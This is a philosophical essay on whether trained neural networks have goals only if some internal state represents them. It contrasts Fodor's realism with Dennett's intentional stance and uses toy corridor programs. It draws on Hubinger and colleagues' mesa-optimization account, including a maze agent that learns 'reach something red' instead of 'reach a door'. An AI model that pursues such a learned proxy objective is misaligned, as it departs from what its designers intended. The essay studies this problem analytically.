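# Does a Neural Network Need an Internally Represented Objective to Have a Goal?

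## What it means to say a network has a goal

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers set by an automatic training process. People who build and study trained networks often say that a game-playing network "wants" to capture a piece, or that a chatbot "aims" to please its user. Such descriptions can be useful even if it is unclear what would make them true. Perhaps a network has a goal only if some part of it represents that goal and drives its behaviour. Or perhaps a network can have a goal that no part of it represents, provided its behaviour fits the goal well enough.

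The disagreement predates modern neural networks and comes from the philosophy of mind, where it concerns human beliefs and desires. It now also arises in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, because researchers want to know whether a trained network contains an objective that someone could find, read and perhaps replace.

### How training produces a network

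A typical network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the output. The *weights* are the numbers the network learns in training, and they stay fixed while it runs. The *activations* are the temporary numbers the units compute for each input.

Engineers use a learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, to set a network's weights instead of writing them by hand. They also choose a measure of success, either a loss (a penalty for bad outputs) or a reward (a score for good ones). The algorithm starts from roughly random weights. It runs the network on some examples, computes the loss, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats these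 steps, often millions of times.

Training produces a network that carries out a *policy*, a mapping from situations to actions. For a network that plays a video game, the policy pairs each possible screen with a button to press. Networks with quite different weights can have the same policy. An ordinary loss depends on the weights only through the outputs they produce, so two networks with identical outputs get identical scores, even if they work differently inside.

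### The objective outside and the objective inside

The best-known attempt to say when a trained network has an objective of its own comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of options, such as plans or possible outputs, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained network that meets this definition. (They use the prefix "mesa-" as the opposite of "meta-": the second optimizer sits one level below the training process.)

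Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends only on its internal structure. A designer searched through possible shapes to find a bottle cap that would keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself does not search, so it is not an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues likewise say that image classifiers in general do not become optimizers just because training reduces their error. A network that predicted the outcomes of several plans and picked the plan with the best predicted outcome would be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, an agent designed with a built-in tree search, and suggest that training might produce a similar algorithm without anyone having designed it.

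If a network runs its own internal search, there are two objectives. The *base objective* is the loss or reward by which the training process selects a network. The *mesa-objective* is the objective that the network's internal search uses. Engineers write down only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever training found that led to good performance on the training examples.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The base objective gives a score of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze the doors are red, so an agent whose internal objective is "reach something red" scores as well as one whose objective is "reach a door". In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent goes to a red object and the second to a door. The reward can no longer correct the first agent, because after training an agent's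 output depends only on its weights and input.

In the same paper, Hubinger and colleagues also define a looser notion, the *behavioral objective*, which is the objective an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour alone. Almost anything has one. A brick's behavioral objective could just be to behave like that brick, so they consider the notion uninformative for systems that are not optimizers. They assume that internal search is enough to make a system pursue a coherent objective, but admit in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

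### What "explicitly represented" requires

Much depends on what "explicitly represented" means. (The same paper's glossary has "internally-represented" instead, which sounds weaker.) The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined explicit representation in a 1982 essay, *Styles of Mental Representation*, and Chandler (2000) quotes the definition in full in *On Being Inexplicit*. On Dennett's definition, a system represents a piece of information explicitly if and only if it contains a physically structured object, such as a formula or a string of symbols, that has an interpretation and sits "in the functionally relevant place", together with some mechanism for reading that object. A shopping list that has fallen behind the fridge still has an interpretation, but it doesn't affect what anyone buys because no one reads it.

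This definition is awkward to apply to neural networks. Chandler notes that philosophers commonly want it to exclude the weights on a network's connections, because the network cannot evaluate information stored there as true or false, or use it in further reasoning. But what a network learns in training is stored in its weights. Activations seem to be better candidates, since later layers use what earlier layers have computed, but whether anything in them counts as a goal is an empirical question.

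Chandler also mentions a rival criterion from the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, who counts information as explicit only if the system can access it quickly, in a time that does not grow with the amount of material to work through. Chandler sets this criterion aside, arguing that once a system has extracted information and used it, the system represents that information explicitly, however long the extraction took.

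### Two positions

Intentional realism, whose leading defender was the philosopher Jerry Fodor, holds that beliefs and desires are real inner states that have content and cause behaviour. On this view, citing a goal explains a network's behaviour only if a state inside the network represents that goal and helps cause that behaviour.

Dennett (1981) sets out the intentional stance in *True Believers*. It is the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour. This test does not require a separate item inside the system for each belief or desire.

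### Two programs in a corridor

A simple program in a corridor illustrates the difference. The corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with the exit at cell 5. The program starts in some cell and at each moment steps left, steps right or stays.

Program A stores the number 5. At each step, it calculates how far each available move would leave it from cell 5 and takes the move that gives the smallest distance. Program B stores a table that lists "right" for cells 1 to 4 and "stay" for cell 5. At each step, it looks up its current cell and follows the entry.

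The two programs make the same moves from any starting cell, so they have the same policy, and any training process that scored them on their moves in this corridor would score them equally. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, A, which searches through at most three options, would be a mesa-optimizer if training had produced it, and B would not.

To make the program go to cell 2 instead, someone would only have to replace the 5 with a 2 in A, but would have to change four of the five entries in B.

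| Cell | B's entry when the target is cell 5 | B's entry when the target is cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right |
| 2 | right | stay |
| 3 | right | left |
| 4 | right | left |
| 5 | stay | left |

In a corridor of a thousand cells with the exit at the far end, the same redirection would still take one change in A but 999 in B.

B does have explicit representations. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the entries in a pocket calculator's lookup table would count as explicit because the calculator uses them as representations. By that reasoning, B explicitly represents five moves. It has no item that stands for the destination.

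In *Inexplicit Information* (1986), the philosopher Robert Cummins describes something closely related to B. He imagines giving someone directions to his house that consist only of left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses, with no address. A person with one set of directions to Cummins's house and another to a friend's could not tell whether the two men live in the same place without following both sets on the road or on a detailed map. Cummins still thinks the directions carry the information about where he lives, since anyone who followed them and ended up at the bus depot would have a right to complain.

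Even A contains no statement that it should be at cell 5, though it does contain the number 5. Cummins distinguishes representing a rule from executing it, and A executes the rule "reduce the distance" without representing it. If the rule were "increase the distance", the same stored 5 would mark a place to avoid. So a stored item counts as a goal only because of what the rest of the program does with it.

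In a 2021 interview for AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Daniel Filan asked Evan Hubinger why we shouldn't define optimizers by their behaviour, since gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour. Hubinger agreed about gradient descent, but said that behaviour in training does not show whether a model has an internal objective or gets the same results with a collection of heuristics, and that the two kinds of model can behave very differently in new situations.

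The corridor example supports his point. If we lengthen the corridor to eight cells and start each program in cell 8, A walks left to cell 5, while B has no entry for cell 8 and does nothing sensible. As in the red-door problem, if the exit also moves to cell 8, A still walks to cell 5, because its objective was to reach cell 5 rather than the exit.

### Four things "internally represented objective" can mean

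People who ask whether a network has an internally represented objective may be asking whether the goal is *decodable* from its internals, *causally used*, *separately stored*, or *retargetable*. This list is not standard in the literature. This report uses it to sort the evidence, and later sections state which of the four each study tests.

A goal is decodable if an outside observer can recover it from the network's weights or activations. This is the weakest of the four, and B already satisfies it, since anyone can scan the table for the entry "stay" and read off cell 5. With more effort, an observer could instead run B from every cell and note where it stops. At some point, though, recovering the goal depends more on the observer's computation than on what the program contains, which is close to the worry behind Kirsh's criterion. Decodable information may also have no effect on behavior.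 Suppose B also had a line that records "exit: 5" and that no instruction reads. An observer would find the line at once, but changing it to "exit: 2" would not change what B does.

Requiring causal use rules out the idle line. A represented goal is causally used if the system's behaviour depends on the representation in the way its content would lead one to expect. If the 5 in A is changed to a 2, for example, A goes to cell 2. B's entries also affect its behaviour, but each specifies only the move to make in one cell. If the "stay" at cell 5 is changed to "left", B shuttles between cells 4 and 5 forever instead of going to a new destination. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes cognitive scientists as looking for an inner surrogate that tracks something outside, and hoping to explain behaviour by how the system manipulates that surrogate. Dennett's definition of explicit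 representation has roughly the same two requirements, an item with an interpretation and a mechanism that reads it.

A program can store and use a decodable item that serves as more than a goal. Suppose a variant of A uses its stored 5 both as its destination and as its record of the corridor's length, and halts with an error whenever its position is beyond that length. The 5 is decodable and the program uses it. But if we change it to 2, the program halts at once in cells 3, 4 and 5 instead of moving to cell 2, because it now treats those cells as outside the corridor. A goal is separately stored only if its representation is distinct from the system's other information and from the machinery that pursues the goal. Some alignment researchers call the place where such a goal is stored a *goal slot*.

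Having a goal slot does not guarantee that a system can pursue a new goal. A system is retargetable if changing only its goal representation redirects it to a new goal and leaves its competence intact. For example, a program could store its target, 5, separately and follow the rule "if the current cell is below the target, step right; otherwise stay". In the original corridor, it makes the same moves as A and B. If the target is changed to 2, it succeeds from cell 1 but stands still in cells 3, 4 and 5 because it cannot go left. Training with the exit always at the right-hand end would never have penalised this inability.

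## Fodor's case that a goal must be an inner cause

Jerry Fodor's best-known defence of intentional realism is the first chapter of *Psychosemantics* (1987), which José Luis Bermúdez reprinted in *Philosophy of Psychology* (2006). Fodor was writing about people, against philosophers who doubted that beliefs and desires would be useful in a serious science of the mind. But he used computers as his model of how a mind could work, so most of his argument also applies to trained networks.

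Fodor stipulates that a psychology endorses beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet three conditions. The states have content, so beliefs can be true or false and desires can be satisfied or frustrated, depending on how the world is. They have causal powers. And a good part of what common sense assumes about beliefs and desires is roughly true of them. Fodor stresses that the same state has both the content and the causal powers. Hamlet's belief that Claudius killed his father is true because of how his father died, and it also causes him to treat his mother badly.

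The third condition is looser than it sounds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, Fodor held that the states in a mature psychology would have content and cause behaviour, but he did not insist that it would keep the everyday categories of belief and desire. So a network could presumably have a goal in Fodor's sense without having anything much like a human desire.

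### The desire box

Fodor calls his account of these states the representational theory of mind. Its first claim covers every attitude a creature can take towards a proposition, such as believing it, hoping for it or desiring it. For desire, the claim is roughly:

> An organism desires that P if and only if it stands in a certain relation, R, to an inner representation that means that P.

The "if and only if" means that bearing R to an inner representation that means that P is both necessary and sufficient for the organism to desire that P. The theory's second claim is that thinking is a series of inner representations in which earlier ones cause later ones.

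To explain R, Fodor borrows a picture from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. Someone who believes that the window is open has a symbol that means "the window is open" in her "belief box", and someone who hopes so has the same symbol in her "hope box". Murat Aydede also mentions a "desire box" in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*. Each box is shorthand for what the system does with the symbols "in" it, not a place in the brain. For example, perception typically supplies the symbols in the belief box, and a decision process combines them with the symbols in the desire box to produce action.

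In this sense, the 5 stored in program A from the corridor example is in A's desire box, because A steps toward whichever cell the stored number refers to.

Fodor had already argued in "Propositional Attitudes" (1978) that the objects of desire must be inner sentences. John Protevi's lecture notes, *Jerry Fodor, "Propositional Attitudes"* (2016), list the five conditions Fodor sets for a theory of attitudes. It should treat attitudes as relations, explain why verbs like "hope" behave so much like verbs of saying, give the objects of attitudes a logical form, and fit psychologists' findings about mental processes. It should also explain how someone can have one attitude and lack another when both concern the same thing. For example, Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but did not want to marry his mother, though they were the same person, so what he wanted depended on how he represented her.

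Sentences fit these conditions well, since two sentences can describe the same woman in different ways. Fodor considers Rudolf Carnap's theory that attitudes relate people to sentences of the language they speak. He rejects it, partly because it has trouble explaining the attitudes of animals without language and how anyone learns a first language, which seems to require already having attitudes. He concludes that the sentences belong to an internal code.

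The same point applies to Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent. On Fodor's view, there can be a fact, even during training, about whether the agent wants doors or red things. That fact depends on which representation is in the agent's desire box.

A realist doesn't have to accept that the code resembles a language. Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, separates the representational theory from a further doctrine about the computations the mind performs on its representations. Dennett (1988), in his *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, points out that Fodor's arguments for a language-like code appear in an appendix and are independent of his main case. So a network whose representations look nothing like sentences could still have goals that are inner causes.

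### From explanation to inner causes

The argument for inner causes has roughly four steps:

1. Goals explain what people do.
2. Explanations of this kind are causal, so a goal that explains an action helped to bring that action about.
3. Only an inner state that has the goal as its content could be the cause.
4. A state can cause behaviour that suits its content only if something in the system explicitly represents that content.

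Donald Davidson gave the classic argument for the second step in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Suppose a woman opens a window on a hot evening while a band plays in the street. She wants to cool down and to hear the band, and either desire would make opening the window sensible. If she opened it to cool down, something must make that desire the reason she acted on. The obvious candidate is that it caused her to act and the other desire did not. Davidson writes, in a passage that Chandler quotes, that unless someone finds a satisfactory alternative, the best argument for the causal theory is that it alone promises to explain the "mysterious connection" between reasons and actions.

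Davidson did not take the later steps. In his introduction to the anthology, Bermúdez counts him among the philosophers who regard everyday explanation by beliefs and desires as a different kind of project from the sciences of the mind and brain. Davidson identified each mental event with some physical event but did not think science would find a separate inner symbol for each desire. So someone can agree that reasons are causes without accepting anything like a desire box.

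Fodor supports the third step by appealing to the form of everyday explanations. He suggests that they rely on a generalisation like this: if someone wants P, believes that she can't have P without Q, and believes that she can bring about Q, then, other things being equal, she will try to bring about Q. The generalisation holds for any P and Q, as long as each stands for the same thing throughout. A desire for cool air leads someone to open a window when combined with a belief about how to get cool air, but leads to no particular action when combined with a belief about how to get to Vienna. So what a mental state causes depends systematically on its content, and Fodor thinks that a psychology without content would miss this.

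In the fourth step, Fodor proposes a way for a physical system to do this. A symbol has a syntax, which he compares to a shape, and that shape can determine the symbol's effects much as a key's shape determines which locks it opens. Logicians have found rules that apply to the shapes of sentences and never lead from true sentences to a false one. A machine that follows such rules can go from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it rains" to "the match is off" without access to what the sentences mean. If thoughts are symbols in such a machine, we can see how one thought could cause another that it also supports.

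Fodor's argument is an inference to the best explanation. He says that every other available theory of mental processes is already known to be false. He wrote decades before anyone trained a neural network to produce a passable essay or a proof, and nobody designed those networks to manipulate sentences in an internal code. A defender of Fodor could reply that training produced such a code anyway, but that claim would need evidence.

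This view also raises the question of whether content causes anything. Bogdan's *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* describes the view as holding that attitudes have causal powers because of their content, "or more exactly" because of a syntactic structure that reflects their content. If the structure is enough to produce the effects, content may seem to play no causal role. Fodor replies that the laws of psychology are stated in terms of contents, while the mechanisms that make those laws true operate one level down, on syntax. Similarly, a geological law about how rivers erode their banks can be true even though physics governs all the water in them.

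In his review, Dennett complains that the chapter's arguments fall short of its rhetoric. He agrees that we cannot do without talk of beliefs and desires in practice, but he finds no argument from its usefulness to Fodor's "hard-core realism". Fodor concedes in a note that a theory could be both indispensable and false. Dennett also asks how Fodor would classify someone who believes in inner states that have content and cause behaviour, but who thinks they are too unlike beliefs and desires to vindicate common sense. Someone who examined a trained network and found many meaningful internal states, but none much like a desire, would be in this position.

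### Core cases, river water and planets

The two conditionals are false if taken literally, as Fodor says. Many desires and beliefs are dormant. Aydede points out that you may have believed for years that lions don't eat with forks without ever having had the thought. Dennett describes a chess program that seems to want its queen out early, although nothing in it states that aim. This looks like an attitude without a representation even while the program is running. There are also representations without attitudes. Aydede notes that when a computer multiplies two numbers, it manipulates ones and zeros in ways that don't correspond to anything we would call a belief or a desire.

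Fodor responds by comparing the theory to the chemists' claim that water is H2O. The Charles River isn't pure H2O, but this doesn't refute the claim. Pure samples are the core cases, and the river's contents count as water because of the H2O in them. Likewise, the theory has to be right only about core cases of desire and can treat the rest as derivative.

For the analogy to work, the theory needs an independent way to identify the core cases, as chemists have for purity. Fodor's criterion comes from the claim about thinking. A desire is a core case when it occurs as an episode in a mental process, as when someone's wish for cool air figures in the thinking that leads her to the window. In those cases the system must explicitly represent the content, which Fodor sums up as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Dormant attitudes are not core cases because, on his view,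 they cause nothing until they become active.

This argument doesn't depend on the counterexamples, but it assumes that thinking is a causal series of representations, which is much of what his critics doubt. Chandler sees two ways to resist it. A critic could find an inner state that has content and causes behaviour even though nothing in the system explicitly represents that content. Or a critic could argue that some attributions of desire explain behaviour without citing inner causes, which Chandler thinks Dennett would need to do.

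Fodor allows that a system need not represent the rules it runs on, and he argues that it can't represent all of them. A computer whose operating principles were only written down inside it would do no more when switched on than a blackboard with the principles chalked on it. So some rules must be built into the machine. But the machine must explicitly represent the material it computes over, such as the positions on a chessboard.

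This division is fairly natural for beliefs, but a goal could fall on either side of it, as programs A and B show. Fodor's theory counts the destination as a cause of behaviour only in A. He gives no separate argument that systems always store what we ordinarily call their goals, the way A stores its destination.

Fodor uses the planets to explain why complying with a rule is not enough to show that a system represents it. The line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, as Kepler discovered. If compliance were enough, we could conclude that the planets represent Kepler's laws. Fodor says that no sensible researcher infers representation from compliance alone. To justify saying that a system represents a rule, we need a causal story in which the rule is the content of some state that helps produce the behaviour, and there is no such story about planets.

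Chandler argues that a more liberal view of representation can also exclude the planets, because their motion has no function and is not adapted to anything. A trained network is harder to exclude than a planet, because training selected its behaviour for doing well on some measure.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The best-known argument that behaviour is not enough comes from Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). Block imagines a machine that has to hold a typed conversation with a judge for, say, an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Programmers write out and store every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line.

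The machine would pass as an intelligent person, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence its replies show belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of internal processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

Block's example is about intelligence, but it can be adapted to goals. Suppose the programmers write every reply as if they were a salesman trying to sell the judge a boat. The machine would steer each conversation to boats and answer every objection. If having a goal is purely a matter of how a system is disposed to behave, this machine has the goal of selling a boat. But it only matches strings and copies out the next line. Program B is the same kind of machine, built for a corridor of five cells.

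One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine, since it would need more stored conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that it only has to be possible in principle, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That seems right, but it limits what we can learn from the example about real systems. A network that behaved as flexibly as the salesman machine could not be storing every conversation, so it would have to produce its replies in a way that needs less storage, which might or might not involve representing the sale. Block's argument shows that a system needs the right kind of internal processing, but it does not support Fodor's further claim that the system needs an explicit representation of the goal.

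### What makes a goal the goal it is

Even if a symbol in the desire box causes behaviour, we still need to explain what makes it a symbol for one thing rather than another. Aydede says that the official position among Fodor's allies is to assume that the basic symbols have meanings and leave the explanation to a separate project. Fodor takes up that project in the last chapter of *Psychosemantics*. According to *Has content been naturalized?*, he wants a theory that uses no notions like "means" or "refers to", and that allows a thinker to have a single contentful state without having any others.

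A natural first theory is that a symbol means whatever causes it to occur. But frogs snap at both flies and small black dots that an experimenter moves past them. If some signal in the frog's brain occurs in both cases, the theory implies that the signal means "fly or black dot", so a frog that snaps at a dot has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this the disjunction problem. It affects goals as much as beliefs, because whether catching a dot satisfies the frog's desire depends on whether the frog wants flies or small dark moving things.

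Fodor's solution is *asymmetric dependence*. On a dark night a cow may make you think "horse", but only because horses make you think "horse" and the cow looks like one. If horses stopped having that effect, cows would too, but if you learned to tell them apart in the dark, horses would still make you think "horse". The cow's effect depends on the horse's but not vice versa, so the thought means *horse*.

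The version that Dennett quotes from the book gives a sufficient condition for a symbol to express the property of being an A:

- Every A causes the symbol to occur when it leaves the right sensory traces and the organism is in an optimal position to pick them up.
- If anything that is not an A also causes the symbol, its doing so depends asymmetrically on As causing the symbol.

In the frog's case, this seems to imply that the signal is about dots rather than flies. Flies set off the signal because they are small, dark and moving. If small, dark, moving things stopped setting it off, flies would stop setting it off too. But if all flies turned white and no longer set it off, black dots still would. The flies' effect depends on the dots' effect, so the signal means something like "small dark moving thing". This answer is definite, but a biologist may dislike it because dots do not feed frogs.

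Dennett has two main objections. First, he doubts that Fodor has avoided talk of purposes. Fodor's condition mentions an organism in an optimal position to sense things, and it is hard to say which position is optimal without some idea of what the organism's senses are for. If purposes have to come in anyway, Fodor might as well have used them to say what the frog wants.

The other objection uses Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet like ours except that its rivers contain XYZ, a different chemical that looks and tastes like H2O. Fodor wants to say that people on Earth who think about water are thinking about H2O. Now suppose that a little stray XYZ reaches Earth and causes Fodor to think "water" in the same way that H2O does, with neither effect depending on the other. Fodor's "water" must then mean "H2O or XYZ", which contradicts what he says about Twin Earth earlier in the book.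 Dennett cautions that he may have traced the counterfactuals incorrectly, since Fodor gives readers little help with them, but he sees no alternative that Fodor would like better.

The bigger problem for goals is the word "optimal", which has no clear meaning for a system until we say what the system is for. The Twin Earth objection depends on two substances that the thinker cannot tell apart, and Fodor's test works better when a system can tell the two candidates apart. If we show the maze agent blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, and its inner signal occurs only for the red objects, the signal means "red" rather than "door".

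Some candidates will escape any such test. In the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, one philosopher points out that whatever natural relation holds between a mental state and cows also holds between that state and undetached cow parts. Gall (2014) likewise argues in *Commonsense Psychology* that Fodor never adequately explains how his theory accounts for an attitude's meaning. If these critics are right, the realist can still say that a goal is an inner cause, but can't always say exactly what the goal is.

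### What a trained network would have to contain

On Fodor's view, a goal explains a network's behaviour only if a state that represents the goal occurs in the network while it runs. The state must get its content from its causal relations to the world, not just from an observer who finds it convenient to read it that way. It must also function as a desire by combining with information about the current situation to produce actions that tend to bring the goal about.

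Of the four meanings of "internally represented objective", Fodor's account requires the goal to be causally used, not just decodable. The goal doesn't need its own storage place, because the desire box is a role rather than a location. It is less clear whether the goal must be retargetable. The relation R is the same whatever the organism desires, so if a representation of cell 2 took over the role of a representation of cell 5, the network should start trying to reach cell 2. But Fodor also allows for a creature with only one contentful state, which would have no other state to put in that role.

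Fodor's theory of content seems to add a further requirement. A goal usually hasn't happened yet, so it can't be causing the state that represents it. The state must therefore get its meaning from other occasions, such as when the network detects an exit in front of it. That suggests looking for a representation that occurs both when the network detects an exit and when it is still on its way to one.

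A network might have no such state, only rules learned in training that tend to take it to exits. Fodor would then say that the network complies with the aim of reaching exits, much as a planet complies with Kepler's laws, but that this aim is not one of the causes of its behavior.

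## Dennett's case that goals need not be stored anywhere

Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none of them meant roughly "I should get my queen out early". If the remark was true, something other than a stored sentence made it true.

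### Three ways to bring a queen out early

Cummins works out how a program could behave like this. He first sets aside the uninteresting possibility that the program might have a rule that, in certain circumstances, creates the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. That piece is usually the queen, so the program would, while running, produce an explicit goal of deploying the queen that nobody had written. Cummins assumes that Dennett had something else in mind.

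In Cummins's first reconstruction, the programmer is trying to keep the queen back. The program therefore considers moves with its lowest-rated pieces first, and goes on to higher-rated pieces only if it finds nothing acceptable. But the programmer designed the scoring mainly for the middle and end of the game, so it heavily favors aggressive moves, and few early moves are aggressive. Suppose a move needs a score of 6 to be acceptable. In the opening, the best pawn move scores 3, the best knight move 4 and the best bishop move 5, the rooks can't move yet, and a queen move scores 7. The program rejects the lower-scoring moves and brings out its queen.

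Cummins calls information of this kind control-implicit. By the time the program gets to the queen, it has in effect assumed that its other moves are not aggressive enough, but it has no record of that assumption. Similarly, if a fault-finding program checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply, checking them carries the information that the power supply is fine.

The second reconstruction relies on the opponent. The program uses a set of weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Strong opponents respond to them in similar ways, which lead to positions where only the queen can protect the program's knights. Cummins says that the goal of bringing the queen out is then "in the environment", and that it is really the opponent's goal.

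In the third case, the program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen." Cummins still attributes the belief that the queen should come out early only to the programmer, because the program executes the rule without representing it, as a rubber band does when it stretches. He thinks a belief must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment against evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand could meet these conditions, but the instruction doesn't.

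The three versions would behave differently in unusual conditions. Against a weak opponent who never threatens the knights, the queen would stay on its starting square in the second version but not in the others. Rescoring the opening moves would change the first version's behaviour but not the third's. The designer's remark fits all three under normal conditions, so it doesn't show which one is correct. Cummins makes a similar complaint that Dennett encourages such descriptions without asking how they relate to what the system explicitly represents.

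### Implicit, potentially explicit and tacit

In *Styles of Mental Representation*, Dennett distinguishes explicit representation from several weaker kinds. A system represents something *implicitly* if it follows logically from what the system represents explicitly. For example, a program that stores "the exit is in the last cell" and "the corridor has five cells" implicitly represents the exit as being in cell 5. If the program can also draw that conclusion, the information is *potentially explicit*. Information can be implicit without being potentially explicit, since the axioms of geometry imply theorems that would take any actual machine far too long to derive.

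Chandler doubts that either kind causes much trouble for Fodor. Dennett imagines four people who have quite different information, but each person's information implies that a murder took place in Trafalgar Square. All four would say yes if asked whether one had. Chandler replies that they would say yes because each can work out the answer when asked, and Fodor already allows for dormant beliefs.

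*Tacit* representation is more of a challenge. The system doesn't explicitly represent the information or anything that implies it, yet the information helps explain what the system does. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator, which outputs 12 for 7 + 5 without consulting any statement of the rules of arithmetic, because its circuits produce results that agree with those rules. Dennett admits that he has defined "tacit" only through examples.

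Chandler adds the example of a neural network, described by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, whose outputs follow Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. Nothing in the network explicitly represents the law. A network trained on a limited number of examples will probably follow the law only roughly, so its weights implement a slightly different rule. Chandler argues that the network still tacitly represents Ohm's law, rather than the rule it implements, because its function is to give outputs that agree with the law. If the law were different, the outputs would have to change too. So what a system tacitly represents depends on its function as well as its behavior.

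### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict an alarm clock's behavior. From the intentional stance, we work out what a rational agent ought to believe in the system's situation and what it ought to want, given the system's purpose. We then predict that the system will do whatever best satisfies those desires, given those beliefs.

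Predictions from the higher stances are riskier but take much less work. You can easily predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at her, but it would be hopeless to try by tracing photons to her eyes and signals along her nerves. Dennett estimates that a chess player using the intentional stance can usually rule out about ninety percent of an opponent's legal moves.

But a useful description can be false. Sailors can navigate well enough by pretending that the stars are fixed to a rotating sphere. A critic could therefore accept everything Dennett says about prediction and still conclude that goals are a convenient fiction.

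### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) replies with an example that doesn't involve minds. He prints a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white dots, starting with black, which makes five black bars. He then adds random noise and asks when the bars are really there in the noisy picture.

His answer depends on how long a description of the picture has to be. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the picture has a pattern, it can be described in fewer bits, such as by stating the rule and then the exceptions. Dennett follows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who counts a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the full list. A pattern is real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

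Information theory tells us how much the rule saves. If the noise flips each dot with probability *p*, the exceptions take on average about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits at 1 percent noise and about 730 at 25 percent, plus a few bits to state the rule. At 50 percent, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing and the bars are no longer there, even though the same program printed the picture.

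Dennett's next example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, is on if exactly three are, and is off otherwise. In principle, someone could arrange the cells into a working computer that runs a chess program, which could take up around ten trillion cells.

Someone who knew only the rule for cells could predict this computer perfectly, but she would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who recognised it as a chess player could often work out its likely next move in her head. Her prediction might be wrong, since the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine. But she would also see what all the arrangements of cells that count as recapturing after the loss of a piece have in common, which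 the first observer would miss.

Dennett calls his view mild realism. People who bet on a real pattern, and allow for the noise, make money. He says that people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers claim to find, but nobody has by betting on them. He also compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a part of the object, but it helps us describe real forces. The centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he has ever lost, which he calls "Dennett's lost sock center", is just as well defined but useless.

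I think this is a good answer to the charge of fiction, at least for descriptions that predict well in advance and in varied circumstances. But it doesn't yet show that a goal can exist without being stored, because the chess program in the Game of Life could store its goals as explicitly as any other program.

### Patterns with no rule behind them

Dennett reads Fodor as thinking that the pattern in people's behaviour comes from a purer version of the same pattern inside their heads, with noise added. The pictures of bars were made this way, because the program that printed them contains the rule "ten black, ten white".

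Dennett then produces similar pictures by another method. He scatters black dots so that they are densest around five points along the row and thin out gradually on either side. He then repeatedly places a window three dots high at random on the picture and changes every dot inside it to the majority colour. Eventually the clusters become bars with fairly sharp edges, although the procedure contains no instruction for where to put an edge.

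A careful observer could still tell the methods apart. The first puts almost all its edges at exactly 10, 20, 30 and so on, while the second often misses by a dot. Dennett says that it can be rational to ignore the difference and describe both pictures as bars. That seems right if we only want to predict the dots, but it's less convincing if we want to change the picture. With the first method, we could widen the black bars by changing a ten to a twelve. The second has no number that specifies the width of a bar, because the width results from how the dots are spread and how the votes turn out.

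Dennett argues that selection can lead a system to behave as if it followed a good rule, even if it doesn't contain the rule. The principles of aerodynamics explain why birds' wings have the shape they do, but birds don't represent those principles. He thinks rules of thought can be like this too, since a system that improves its own design would tend to settle into behaviour that a wise designer would have chosen.

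Gradient descent also improves a system step by step, so it could presumably produce goal-directed behaviour without a stored goal. But storing a goal might be a good way to get a high score, in which case training could produce a system that stores one. Dennett's argument shows that goal-directed behaviour without a stored goal is possible, but not how common it is.

### Does the attribution explain anything?

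According to Chandler, Fodor treats the queen rule as procedural knowledge. That would make the designer's remark a derivative attribution, with no inner state to make it explanatory. Dennett can reply that we can still use the remark to predict what the program does, and that predicting behavior in this way also explains it.

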